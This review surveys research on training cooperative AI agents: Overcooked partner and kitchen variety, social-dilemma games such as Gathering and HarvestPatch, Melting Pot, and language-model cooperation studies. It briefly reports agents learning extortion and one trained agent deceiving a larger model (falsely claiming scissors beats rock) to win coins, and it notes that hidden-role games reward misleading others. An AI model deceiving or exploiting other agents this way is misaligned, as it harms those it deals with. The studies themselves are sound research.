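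One study compared several ways of training agents on small, randomly generated kitchens, using a billion steps for each. When tested with unfamiliar partners in three classic floor plans, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves averaged 23.9 points, while those that had practised with randomly made partners averaged 49.9. Both groups trained on random kitchens, so the difference is a fairly direct estimate of what partner variety adds when the environment already varies. In Forced Coordination, however, training with random partners lowered the score slightly, from 12.7 to 9.7.

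The choice of test partners may have made the gain look larger. In their main experiments, Ruhdorfer and colleagues included partners that stand still, act at random or do only part of the job, and they adapted the same set for this comparison. Agents trained with erratic partners were better prepared for these than agents trained with competent copies. Their human study, in which 12 participants played 144 games, tested only agents trained in a single kitchen, so it doesn't show how the combined method works with people.

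Training with varied partners can't make up for not knowing how to cook in a new kitchen, though, and learning to cook in new kitchens is harder than some results suggest. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, the most successful agents trained in kitchens with freely placed walls averaged 13.1 points in the five classic kitchens, less than the value of one soup. Agents trained in the classic kitchens averaged 216.8. The first group was playing with copies of themselves, so unfamiliar partners can't have been the main problem.

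About a quarter of the random training kitchens were impossible to complete, and many others required long walks for each soup. PAIRED produced the best results. It trains a second program to design kitchens where the agent does much worse than another agent can. But its designs tended to stay open and simple, while the agents failed most often in narrow corridors.

The same researchers retrained the agents of Jha and colleagues and tested them in 32 kitchens made by rotating, mirroring or narrowing a simple square room. The retrained agents averaged 0.46 points, while the PAIRED agents averaged 19.9. This preliminary check suggests that training on five floor plans doesn't prepare an agent for a new one, even with $10^{17}$ ways of placing objects on them. The agents of Zhang and colleagues trained with the same generator and may have the same weakness.

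### Choosing the partner and the place together

If partners and environments both vary, there are far more combinations than an agent can practise. One solution is to select the most instructive ones, and work on competitive games explains why it can be a mistake to select the partner and the environment separately. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, rank combinations by regret, which is how much more the best possible player would have scored against the same opponent in the same place. They give this example of an agent's regret:

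| Opponent | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The agent's average regret is highest against C among the opponents and in place 3 among the places. A designer who selects opponents and places separately will therefore train the agent on C in place 3, where its regret is 0.4, and not on A in place 1, where its regret is 0.6, the highest of any pairing. How dangerous an opponent is can depend on the place. One who attacks head-on, for instance, may be dangerous only where there is nothing to hide behind.

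MAESTRO keeps frozen past versions of the agent as opponents and, for each one, stores the environments where the agent's regret was highest. Training then concentrates on the opponent whose stored environments include the one with the highest regret. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this in a laser-tag game and a car race, on levels and tracks that the agents had never seen. MAESTRO agents beat six combinations of simpler methods that select opponents and environments separately. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates.

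This is strong evidence for joint selection in competitive games, but it doesn't apply directly to cooperative ones. Past versions of an agent make useful opponents because a good player must still beat old strategies. As partners, they would mostly share the agent's conventions. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* leaves MAESTRO out of its comparison because MAESTRO's way of choosing opponents is hard to adapt to cooperation.

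When players share a reward, a partner can be difficult without being useful to practise with. The hardest partner may be one that stands in a doorway all game, which teaches an agent little. Selecting partners by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, should screen these out, because even a perfect agent would score badly with them. But the best possible score is unknown, so designers have to estimate it. A study by You et al. found that an agent learned more when its training kitchens were selected from 6,000 solvable ones by its actual score rather than by estimated regret.

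Ruhdorfer and colleagues instead select partners for a single kitchen by running ten games with each candidate and keeping those whose scores vary most. If a pair succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise scores zero, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the pair succeeds half the time. The agent therefore practises with partners it succeeds with only some of the time.

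For joint selection, they divide the variance by the square of the mean, so that kitchens with different typical scores are comparable. In the same simple case, the result is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This equals 1 when the pair succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds once in ten games. The joint rule therefore favours combinations that rarely work, not the "intermediate difficulty" that justified the original rule. It still raised the average from 49.9 points with random combinations to 58.9, but that gain is only about a third of the gain from adding random partners. For a designer with limited time, having some variety in both environments and partners seems to matter more than selecting the combinations carefully.

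### Changing the environment to change the partner

Kang and colleagues use changes in the environment as a way of producing different partners. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, penalises partners for approaching certain situations, such as standing in a particular corner. During their own training, the partners receive

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon},$$

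where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, each $\tilde s$ is a blocked situation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows as the game gets closer to a blocked situation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ stops it from becoming infinite. A partner that can't comfortably use the left side of the kitchen learns to work on the right. Blocking the only onion pile would just make the partner useless, so the program gradually learns to avoid blocking situations that are essential to the task.

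The main agent never receives the penalties given to its partners and doesn't know what they are avoiding. It spends half its training with copies of itself and half with these penalized partners. In Counter Circuit, removing either half lowered agents' scores with partners they hadn't trained with, from 168 after the full training to 69 without the copies and 38 without the penalized partners.

A game with four agents and four goals shows why State-Blocked Coordination can work better than a pool of separately trained agents. There are $4!=24$ ways to assign the agents to the goals, and each self-play run settles on one. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with strangers. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with strangers only to 236, presumably because its pool still missed many of the assignments. State-Blocked Coordination raised it to 957. Blocking a goal forces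 the partners to find another assignment, so the designer doesn't have to rely on a random seed to produce it.

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, Kang and colleagues' agents scored 316 with partners they hadn't trained with, while agents trained by self-play across many kitchens scored 175. Kang and colleagues' agents also needed only a hundredth as many training steps. However, the method was tuned separately for each environment, which may account for some of its lead. The agents also learn in one kitchen at a time, so the method doesn't address new kitchens.

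The result makes the choice between environments and partners look less clear-cut. A penalty changes the environment's structure by changing what the kitchen rewards, but it affects the main agent only through its partners' habits. The same agent trained alone with the penalties would have learned to avoid corners, whereas training with partners that avoid them taught it to work around others' peculiarities.

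### Restraint or weak harvesting in the orchard

Of the games in these studies, HarvestPatch comes closest to testing a cooperative disposition, because each player keeps its own apples. When a patch has three or more apples left, each missing apple has a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at every step, so it returns after about 40 steps on average. The average wait rises to 200 steps when two apples are left and to 1,000 steps, the length of the whole game, when one is left. An empty patch never recovers, so a player who eats the last apple gains one point but ends the patch for everyone.

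McKee and colleagues placed one agent in a group of five from a different training run and recorded how many apples the single agent collected. It collected the most when it had trained on one layout and the group had trained on 10,000, and the fewest when the reverse was true. This held on both familiar and new layouts.

One possible explanation is that training on many layouts taught agents restraint, which greedier agents then exploited. Agents that leave a few apples in each patch would provide a steady supply for a newcomer that takes everything. If they joined a greedy group, they would hold back while the others emptied the orchard. If this explanation is right, environment variety produced something like a cooperative disposition, but also left the agents open to exploitation.

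But the agents trained on many layouts may have been slower at gathering apples. That would leave more apples for a fast newcomer who joined them, and few for them when they joined a faster group, even if no agent showed restraint. Both explanations are interpretations, because the published scores don't show what the agents did when a patch was nearly empty.

Groups trained on 10,000 layouts collected more on new layouts than groups trained on one. This doesn't rule out that the groups trained on more layouts were slower, because slow players in this game can collect more as a group by accidentally leaving patches time to regrow.

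The results on new layouts support the restraint explanation somewhat more. On a familiar layout, an agent trained only there knows where every patch is, which could explain its advantage. But agents trained on one layout also came out ahead in mixed groups on new layouts, where they lacked this knowledge and agents trained on thousands of orchards should have been better at finding apples. The single-layout agents may also have been more aggressive in firing a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

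A researcher could test the explanations by recording how quickly each agent picks from a full patch and how often it eats the last apple. A restrained agent would pick quickly at first and then stop, while a weak harvester would be slow throughout.

Even clear restraint would not prove that the agents were willing to sacrifice. During training, all six players were copies of the same agent, so an agent that spared a patch could usually expect the others to spare it too and could harvest from it later. The agents also stopped learning before they met the greedier group, so the experiments do not show whether they would have kept sparing the last apple after repeatedly losing it to another player.

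## Cooperation when interests conflict

Two cooks who share every reward have no reason to be selfish. Mixed-motive games are a better test of a cooperative disposition because players can gain at each other's expense. Cooperation in these games still isn't necessarily evidence of a disposition, because most of the agents in this research maximise only their own reward and will learn to cooperate whenever that increases it. An agent with a cooperative disposition would keep cooperating after it stopped benefiting.

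### Scarce apples and shared prey

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move, but a fishing fleet that wants to preserve its stock has to hold back for years and may first have to learn how. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two video games in which cooperation also takes many moves.

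They call a game a sequential social dilemma if the long-run scores of a cooperative and a defecting policy fit a certain pattern. Let $R$ be what each of two cooperators earns and $P$ what each of two defectors earns. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $T$ and the cooperator earns $S$. The game is a dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,$$

and either $T>R$, so that players have a greedy reason to defect, or $P>S$, so that they have reason to fear a partner who defects.

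In the first game, Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed for a while. Hits earn no points, but the player who remains has all the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most often where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time. They mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful and removal mattered little.

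In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the distance led to more joint captures. Some pairs found each other first and hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The researchers chose what the environment rewarded, so they could gather a kind of evidence that the field studies of whalers and fishermen could not provide. Each agent's partner also behaved differently between versions, but only because it was learning in the same changed environment.

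The results are less useful as evidence of disposition, because cooperating can be in an agent's own interest. In the most abundant versions of Gathering, apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, so an agent loses nothing by not firing. Similarly, a wolf that waits for its partner has a larger expected reward.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' habits could outlast the conditions that produced them. To fill in their tables of scores, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents trained in the abundant versions and aggressive agents trained in the scarce ones, and matched them across the whole range of conditions. In many of these conditions, the peaceful agents lost to aggressive rivals because they didn't fire back. But the agents weren't trained further during these test games, so they had no chance to adapt.

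### Patience and ability

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience favours cooperation because the losses from defecting come later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners settle on cooperation because they value future rewards over the short-term gain from defecting.

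In Gathering, the timing is reversed. Chasing and aiming take time now, and the extra apples come later. An agent that discounts rewards by 1 percent per step values an apple 25 steps away at $0.99^{25}\approx0.78$ of an immediate apple, while one that discounts by 10 percent values it at 0.07, so the patient agent has much more reason to attack. Patience favours actions whose rewards come later, whether or not those actions are cooperative.

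The effect of network size shows how easily a difference in skill can be mistaken for a difference in disposition. Agents with larger networks attacked rivals more in one game and hunted together more in the other. Both behaviors are harder than the alternatives, since hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. An agent with a small network may therefore seem peaceful because it can't aim at a rival, or selfish because it can't coordinate with a partner.

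### Twelve agents in one orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied an orchard much like HarvestPatch. A missing apple has a 10 percent chance of growing back at each step if more than four apples remain nearby, 5 percent if three or four remain, and 1 percent if one or two remain. If none remain, it never grows back in that game. An agent alone in a small orchard learned to leave enough apples for later.

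For about the first 900 games, twelve agents learning together wandered around the orchard, picked the apples they found and collected plenty. Then they became efficient harvesters and stripped the orchard. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they were moving at random.

After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. It recovered because the agents had learned to fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps, not because they had learned restraint. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

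Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, although the average harvest was highest when seven players didn't use it. Someone who saw only the number of apples would wrongly conclude that these agents had learned to cooperate.

The layout of the map also affected behavior. Where walls left only one entrance to each region, some agents learned to keep others out, and the harvest became much more unequal than in maps without interior walls. In a separate experiment where only one of the twelve agents had the beam, that agent guarded a territory and kept its apples growing while the others stripped the rest of the map. Keeping others out can protect a resource without making any agent more willing to share it, because even a selfish agent has reason to hold back when it benefits from its own restraint.

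Later studies add detail to this picture but change it little. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) describes independent agents trained in several variants of one environment. Depending on the variant, the agents settled on either a worse outcome than they could have achieved together or a mixture of strategies.

Cooperation can depend on how quickly the environment responds to agents' choices, as well as on payoffs. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) models a large population whose choices change the state of a resource, which changes the payoff for cooperating. In one version, a resource that responded quickly soon ran out, and the population stayed uncooperative. When the resource responded more slowly, cooperation had time to spread before the resource could run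 out.

The effect of scarcity is less clear for language models. *The Energy Society* (2026) puts agents in a simulation where they must take jobs to stay active, and one experiment cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models stayed active for every round. But these figures measure survival, and an agent can survive either by helping others or by taking jobs from them.

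### How varied partners can lead to cooperation

In all these experiments, agents learned alongside other learners, and the researchers changed the environment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead changed the partners and used the same game throughout, a 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting therefore earns an agent one more point in the current round whatever its partner does, and ordinary learning agents trained only with each other end up defecting.

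Weis and colleagues had each learning agent play half its games with another learner and half with a partner from a random pool. Pool partners don't learn. Each has five fixed probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. The learning agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, but it can remember the whole game so far.

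To see what such a pool teaches, take a simpler partner that reacts only to the agent's last move. It cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent cooperates and $q$ after the agent defects. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by $p-q$. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, so cooperating pays if

$$2(p-q)>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p-q>\tfrac12 .$$

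If a program draws $p$ and $q$ evenly between 0 and 1, only one partner in eight meets this condition. The partners in the experiment are more complicated, but most of them probably reward defection too. So the agents can't be learning to cooperate just by meeting cooperative partners. Weis and colleagues explain the change in steps, and tested the first three separately:

1. **The agent learns to read its partner.** No single strategy works against the whole pool. The agent has to use the early rounds to work out what its partner is like, then switch to whatever pays best. Its network doesn't change during the game. It adapts by using its memory of earlier rounds, which researchers call in-context learning.
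2. **A partner can exploit this.** Weis and colleagues froze an agent from the first step and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best choice while keeping most of the benefit. For example, an extorter might cooperate 60 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. A partner that always cooperates then earns 0.2 points per round, which is better than the zero it would get by defecting, while the extorter earns 1.4.
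3. **Two extorters make each other cooperate.** When two agents with this strategy meet, each makes cooperation pay for the other, and each adapts to what pays. They become more cooperative within a game. Training then reinforces the change, so they start later games more cooperatively.
4. **The mixed pool combines these pressures.** The random partners force the agent to keep adapting, which leaves it open to influence. The other learners have a reason to use that influence, and they are open to influence themselves.

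With the mixed pool, agents converged on cooperation under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, with ten random seeds. One algorithm was standard, and the other, their own, learns to predict how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted results.

The separate tests support the explanation better for the paper's own algorithm than for the standard one. An extorter trained with the standard algorithm earned more, about 1.25 against 0.9, but its irregular play looked more like a trick that worked on one particular opponent than steady extortion. Pairs of these agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into defection.

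Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the full set-up. When they took away the random partners, the learners ended in mutual defection, as someone who believes in partner variety would expect. Cooperation also collapsed when they kept the random partners but told the agent at the start of each game whether its partner was another learner and, if not, what the partner's five probabilities were.

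So partner variety was necessary but not sufficient. Variety helped because it forced the agent to infer what its partner was like. An agent that already knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate strategy for that case, and never has to find out whether cooperation would benefit it. This fits the suggestion from the Overcooked studies that a good pool of partners teaches an agent to form expectations about its partner.

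Since the payoffs never changed, this is strong evidence that partners alone can move selfish learners from defection to cooperation. But the cooperation is entirely conditional. The agents mostly defected once they recognised a random partner that didn't reciprocate. They cooperate with other learners because those learners make it worthwhile, so their behaviour is closer to skilled repeated bargaining than to generosity. Weis and colleagues expect the same process to work in large language models, which already adapt in context, but they tested it only with small networks in one two-player game.

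### New company in a familiar place

Melting Pot, a collection of tests for groups of agents, covers many more kinds of conflict. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) divide each test into a substrate, which is the physical setting, including the map, objects and rules, and a background population of other, pre-trained agents. Designers can train their agents in the substrate without limit, but those agents meet the background population only in the test.

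Some tests place a few unfamiliar agents among a majority of the designer's agents to see whether the group keeps cooperating. In other tests, the designer's agents are the minority and have to adapt to the majority. In the game Clean Up, for instance, players eat berries that stop growing if a river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns the cleaner no direct reward. One of the background agents built for a later contest cleans only when others do, so cleaning may not start for a long time if a newcomer also waits for others.

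In the original tests, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. A likely reason is that an agent whose training partners all work for the group never learns to deal with partners that take advantage of it.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these substrates. The final round tested entries from 23 teams in 51 new scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier method. Because the substrates were familiar, the competition tested how agents handled new partners rather than new environments. It also ranked teams by their own agents' average reward, so an entry could do well without benefiting the other agents.

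That seems to have happened. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used labels that marked which cooperative abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They modelled an entry's expected score as

$$\Lambda=\prod_j\left[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\right],$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario requires ability $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_j$ is the estimated chance that the entry has that ability, and $\rho$ reflects how well it does when the ability isn't needed. The highest-scoring entries stood out mainly for their high $\rho$. Some entries with lower scores seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team had written rules by hand for each substrate.

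Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 labels, leaving out duplicates and any label that wasn't associated with lower scores. This weakens the analysis, because the selection guaranteed that entries would generally do better where the abilities weren't needed. The selection doesn't so easily explain why this advantage was larger for the top entries, and the hand-written winner clearly succeeded without general cooperative ability.

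A 2024 contest applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based situations, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. Scores depended on how many players cooperated. All 25 teams used the same language model and competed by writing the surrounding program, which handled functions such as memory and planning.

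The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five entries did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" supplied for comparison. Entries had particular trouble persuading others and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants found that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their programs too closely to those scenarios. The model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small and now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The drop from practice to test is more likely to remain relevant, because designers can still tune a program too closely to familiar cases when they use a better model.

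### Habits that language models start with

The agents in Gathering and the repeated prisoner's dilemma began with random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with habits learned from human text and from further training by the company that built it. On one view, these habits matter more than anything a designer adds afterwards.

Results from older models give this view some support. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a study in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at least as cooperatively as a typical person, though the models differed substantially. The researchers gave the models only instructions, so their habits came from earlier training. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played against 240 classic strategies and matched or outperformed the best of them, such as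 tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But the models were worse than people at adapting when the situation changed.

The large differences between companies' models, described earlier, suggest the same conclusion. But human text describes many kinds of people dealing with one another in many situations, so a model may have absorbed both kinds of variety before anyone trains it on a game.

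### How training can remove cooperation

If these habits are a stable disposition, they should survive some training in settings that reward selfishness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this with models from several families in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves called A and B, so the models would be less likely to rely on what they had read about the game. They also built two games about dividing items.

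In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. A private draw of rock, paper or scissors decides who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players send each other a message, then each asks for some number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

When both players ask for all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they let the player who values the coins more take them all, the average is 50. Each player is equally likely to be the one who values them more, so both do better over many rounds by letting that player take them.

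Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, with each copy maximising its own reward. Every model they tried became greedy in every game, though in the prisoner's dilemma all of them had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other honestly what they had drawn and then asked for all the coins.

The models lost their cooperative habits after practice in a setting that rewarded greed, even though nobody was trying to make them selfish. This is a serious problem for the view that earlier training determines whether a model cooperates. Piche and colleagues didn't test the models in unrelated games, so we don't know whether they became selfish in general.

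One remedy is to reward each agent for the total that both players earn. Agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but they were also easy to exploit.

| Players in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on total reward, both | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on total reward, and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
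| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, and trained on total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize the players' total reward earned less against a greedy player than greedy players earned against each other. This may be the same weakness that appeared in Melting Pot.

### Reciprocity in the learning rule

Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues adapted, changes how an agent learns from its actions. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

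$$A_t^{\text{own}}+\beta\gamma\,A_t^{\text{partner}}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{\text{own}},$$

where $t$ is the current step, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of more distant steps and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for the agent, and training then favours actions that also help the partner. If things have gone badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

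The resulting agents cooperated with one another most of the time. They stopped when a partner became greedy and resumed when the partner cooperated again. But they took more than an equal share from partners who always cooperated. Like the agents of Weis and colleagues, they cooperated in their own interests.

Reciprocity changed which strategies benefited other agents. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, and the new agent learned to exploit it. Sometimes the new agent claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a new learner found no way to gain by cheating and learned to cooperate. A designer who controls only one agent may therefore improve how others behave towards it.

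The agents also practised with stored earlier versions of themselves, but these varied partners alone did not produce cooperation. When Piche and colleagues kept the partners and removed the added term from the learning rule, the agents became greedy in every run. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 2.96 to 1.0. When they instead removed the earlier versions, agents became greedy in the item-splitting game without messages, but scores in Trust-and-Split hardly changed.

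This seems to conflict with the result that a mixed pool can produce cooperation under ordinary learning. The pools may explain the difference. An agent's earlier selves probably resemble it, and if it is becoming greedy, so are they. The random partners used by Weis and colleagues differed enough that the agent had to work out which one it was playing with. The two studies also used very different games and networks, and neither tested the random pool with these language models and this training method together.

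Advantage Alignment isn't reliable yet. Two of eight runs still ended with greedy behavior, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. The method also requires information about how well the partner is doing during training, which may be impossible to get when the partner belongs to another company.

### Whether training carries over to new games

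Piche and colleagues tested their agents with new partners, but in games the agents had already practised. Training in some social games can carry over to others, at least for skill. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three hidden-role games. The model's win rate rose from 57 to 81 percent in those games and from 40 to 54 percent in games it hadn't practised. The improvement held against an opponent it had not played before.

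Training for too long made the model more specialised in the games it had practised and worse at new ones. The researchers had to use the new games to decide which version of the model to keep.

Skill at hidden-role games also does not imply a willingness to cooperate. Players often win these games by misleading others, so a model could get better at all of them without becoming more inclined to give anything up.

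Kutasov and colleagues studied something closer to disposition in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

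The narrow training in that study resembles practice in a single kitchen, because the model improved at little besides the task it was trained on. The broader training taught the model how to think about a kind of situation, rather than giving it more versions of the same task. Neither a generator of layouts nor a pool of partners does this directly. The tests measured misbehaviour, not generosity, so we don't yet know whether similar training would make a model hold back in an orchard full of greedy players.

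## What the human evidence can tell designers of AI training

Whalers who hunt in crews share more than farmers who work alone. A designer who wants agents to hold back in an orchard full of greedy players might hope to learn from that. The argument from the field studies to AI training runs as follows:

1. People whose livelihood depends on cooperation have norms that favour sharing.
2. The livelihood causes the norms.
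3. Artificial agents respond to their environments as people do.
4. Designers who want cooperative agents should therefore train them in varied environments.

Henrich and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, since their study isn't about AI. Jha and colleagues make a looser comparison with people: a novice cook who has mastered a family recipe with her parents can easily make it at home with her spouse. The cook learned with only a few people, but she changes her kitchen and her partner at the same time, so the example doesn't favour varied kitchens over varied partners.

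### From livelihood to norms

The field study found that societies with higher payoffs to cooperation made larger offers, but the researchers could not tell which caused which. Their ranking of societies by these payoffs is also an awkward measure for a designer because, as Henrich and colleagues write, it "in a sense" measures whether a society has cooperative institutions beyond the family. Lamalera ranks high for its large whaling crews, which hold together partly because people follow rules for dividing the catch. Correlating the ranking with offers therefore partly compares one kind of cooperation with another. A measure of how much people would gain by working together, whether or not they do, would be closer to what a designer controls.

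There is better evidence that the setting can produce a cooperative disposition. Peysakhovich and Rand randomly assigned people to games that did or didn't reward cooperation, and those whose games rewarded it later gave more to strangers. The study of Brazilian fishermen suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory, although only eleven villages took part.

Henrich and colleagues cite older research that is consistent with this, but it also suggests that the effect may be indirect. In experiments from the 1930s, people came to like their coworkers more when tasks had shared rewards and less when tasks were competitive, but liking coworkers doesn't necessarily make people generous to strangers. Other studies found a strong association between how much independence people have at work and the values they teach their children. If livelihood affects norms partly through what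 parents teach, a designer who copies only the work leaves out part of the cause.

There is fairly good evidence that settings that reward cooperation can make people share more, at least for a while. It is less clear how much of the difference in sharing between societies arose this way.

### One environment or thousands

The field study compared societies that each have one main way of life, and these ways of life reward cooperation to different degrees. If livelihood causes norms, the results are a reason to train AI agents in environments that reward cooperation, but not a reason to train them in many different environments.

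The public goods game shows the difference between changing a game's setting and changing its payoffs. With four players and a factor of 1.5, each unit a player contributes returns 0.375 units to that player. A program could place this game in 10,000 different rooms, and players would still lose money by contributing in every one. If the designer kept one room but raised the factor to 5, each unit would return 1.25, and even a selfish player would contribute everything. Procedural generation usually changes the setting but not the payoffs. For example, Jha and colleagues' kitchens all have the same rules and the same reward for soup.

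If an agent contributes when the factor is raised to 5, that doesn't prove it has a cooperative disposition, because contributing is then in its own interest. The test is how it behaves later, in a game where giving lowers its own payoff. In the human experiments, people carried their habits into such games.

Training in varied environments may help with that step. The Orma gave according to their wealth in the game that resembled a harambee but not in the ultimatum game, so people can associate a norm with a particular occasion. Henrich and colleagues also describe experiments in which players contributed less to a common fund when the researcher described it as an investment than when the researcher described it as being for a social event, although the payoffs were identical. An agent that learns to share in one orchard might similarly associate sharing with that orchard, and practice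 in many orchards could weaken that association.

But variety in the training games could also make greed generalize. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained, each on its own rewards, became greedy in every game. If a designer generated thousands of versions of those games without changing what they reward, the models' greed would probably carry over to more situations. Variety would then generalize whatever behavior the rewards encourage, but would not make the models cooperative by itself.

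People seem to carry what they learn in one game into others without varied training. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants practised under one set of rules for roughly 40 to 50 rounds, and those rules affected how they then behaved in several other games. However, the participants already had a lifetime of varied experience, which an agent that begins with random behaviour lacks, so variety in training may matter more for such an agent.

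The field finding about markets comes closest to supporting a role for variety of situations, but the data can't separate the effect of variety from that of meeting more strangers. A herder who also sells cattle and works for wages deals with more kinds of situation than a forager does. People in market societies also meet more strangers: the field team ranked societies by how important anonymous dealings are, and that ranking correlated 0.93 with market integration.

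### Partners as part of the environment

A learning agent's environment is hard to separate from its partners, because a partner's behaviour helps determine which actions earn a reward. A designer therefore can't easily vary one at a time. Peysakhovich and Rand define an institution as anything outside a person that affects incentives, and their examples include reputation and punishment by third parties, which both depend on what other people do.

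Self-play links the environment and the partner even more closely, because the partner is a copy of the agent and changes whenever the agent does. Jha and colleagues' method therefore removes variety in partners but can't hold the partner's behaviour fixed. Kang and colleagues use the link by penalising partners for entering parts of a kitchen, which changes the habits the main agent has to work around.

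The kitchens also do not fully determine what partners do. Zhang and colleagues looked at several agents that had each trained by self-play on the same range of kitchens. When holding an onion below a pot, some agents tended to walk left, while others moved up to use the pot.

A stag hunt shows how payoffs and partners combine. Each hunter chooses between going after big game with a partner and hunting small game alone. Hunting alone always pays 3. A joint hunt pays each hunter 4, but a hunter who goes after big game while the partner stays away gets nothing. If a share $p$ of possible partners join, going after big game pays $4p$ on average, so it is the better choice only if

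$$4p>3,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>0.75 .$$

If the big game becomes more valuable and a joint hunt yields 6 for each hunter, the condition becomes $6p>3$, so joining is the better choice when more than half of the partners join.

| Partners who join | Average from joining, catch worth 4 | Average from joining, catch worth 6 | Hunting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
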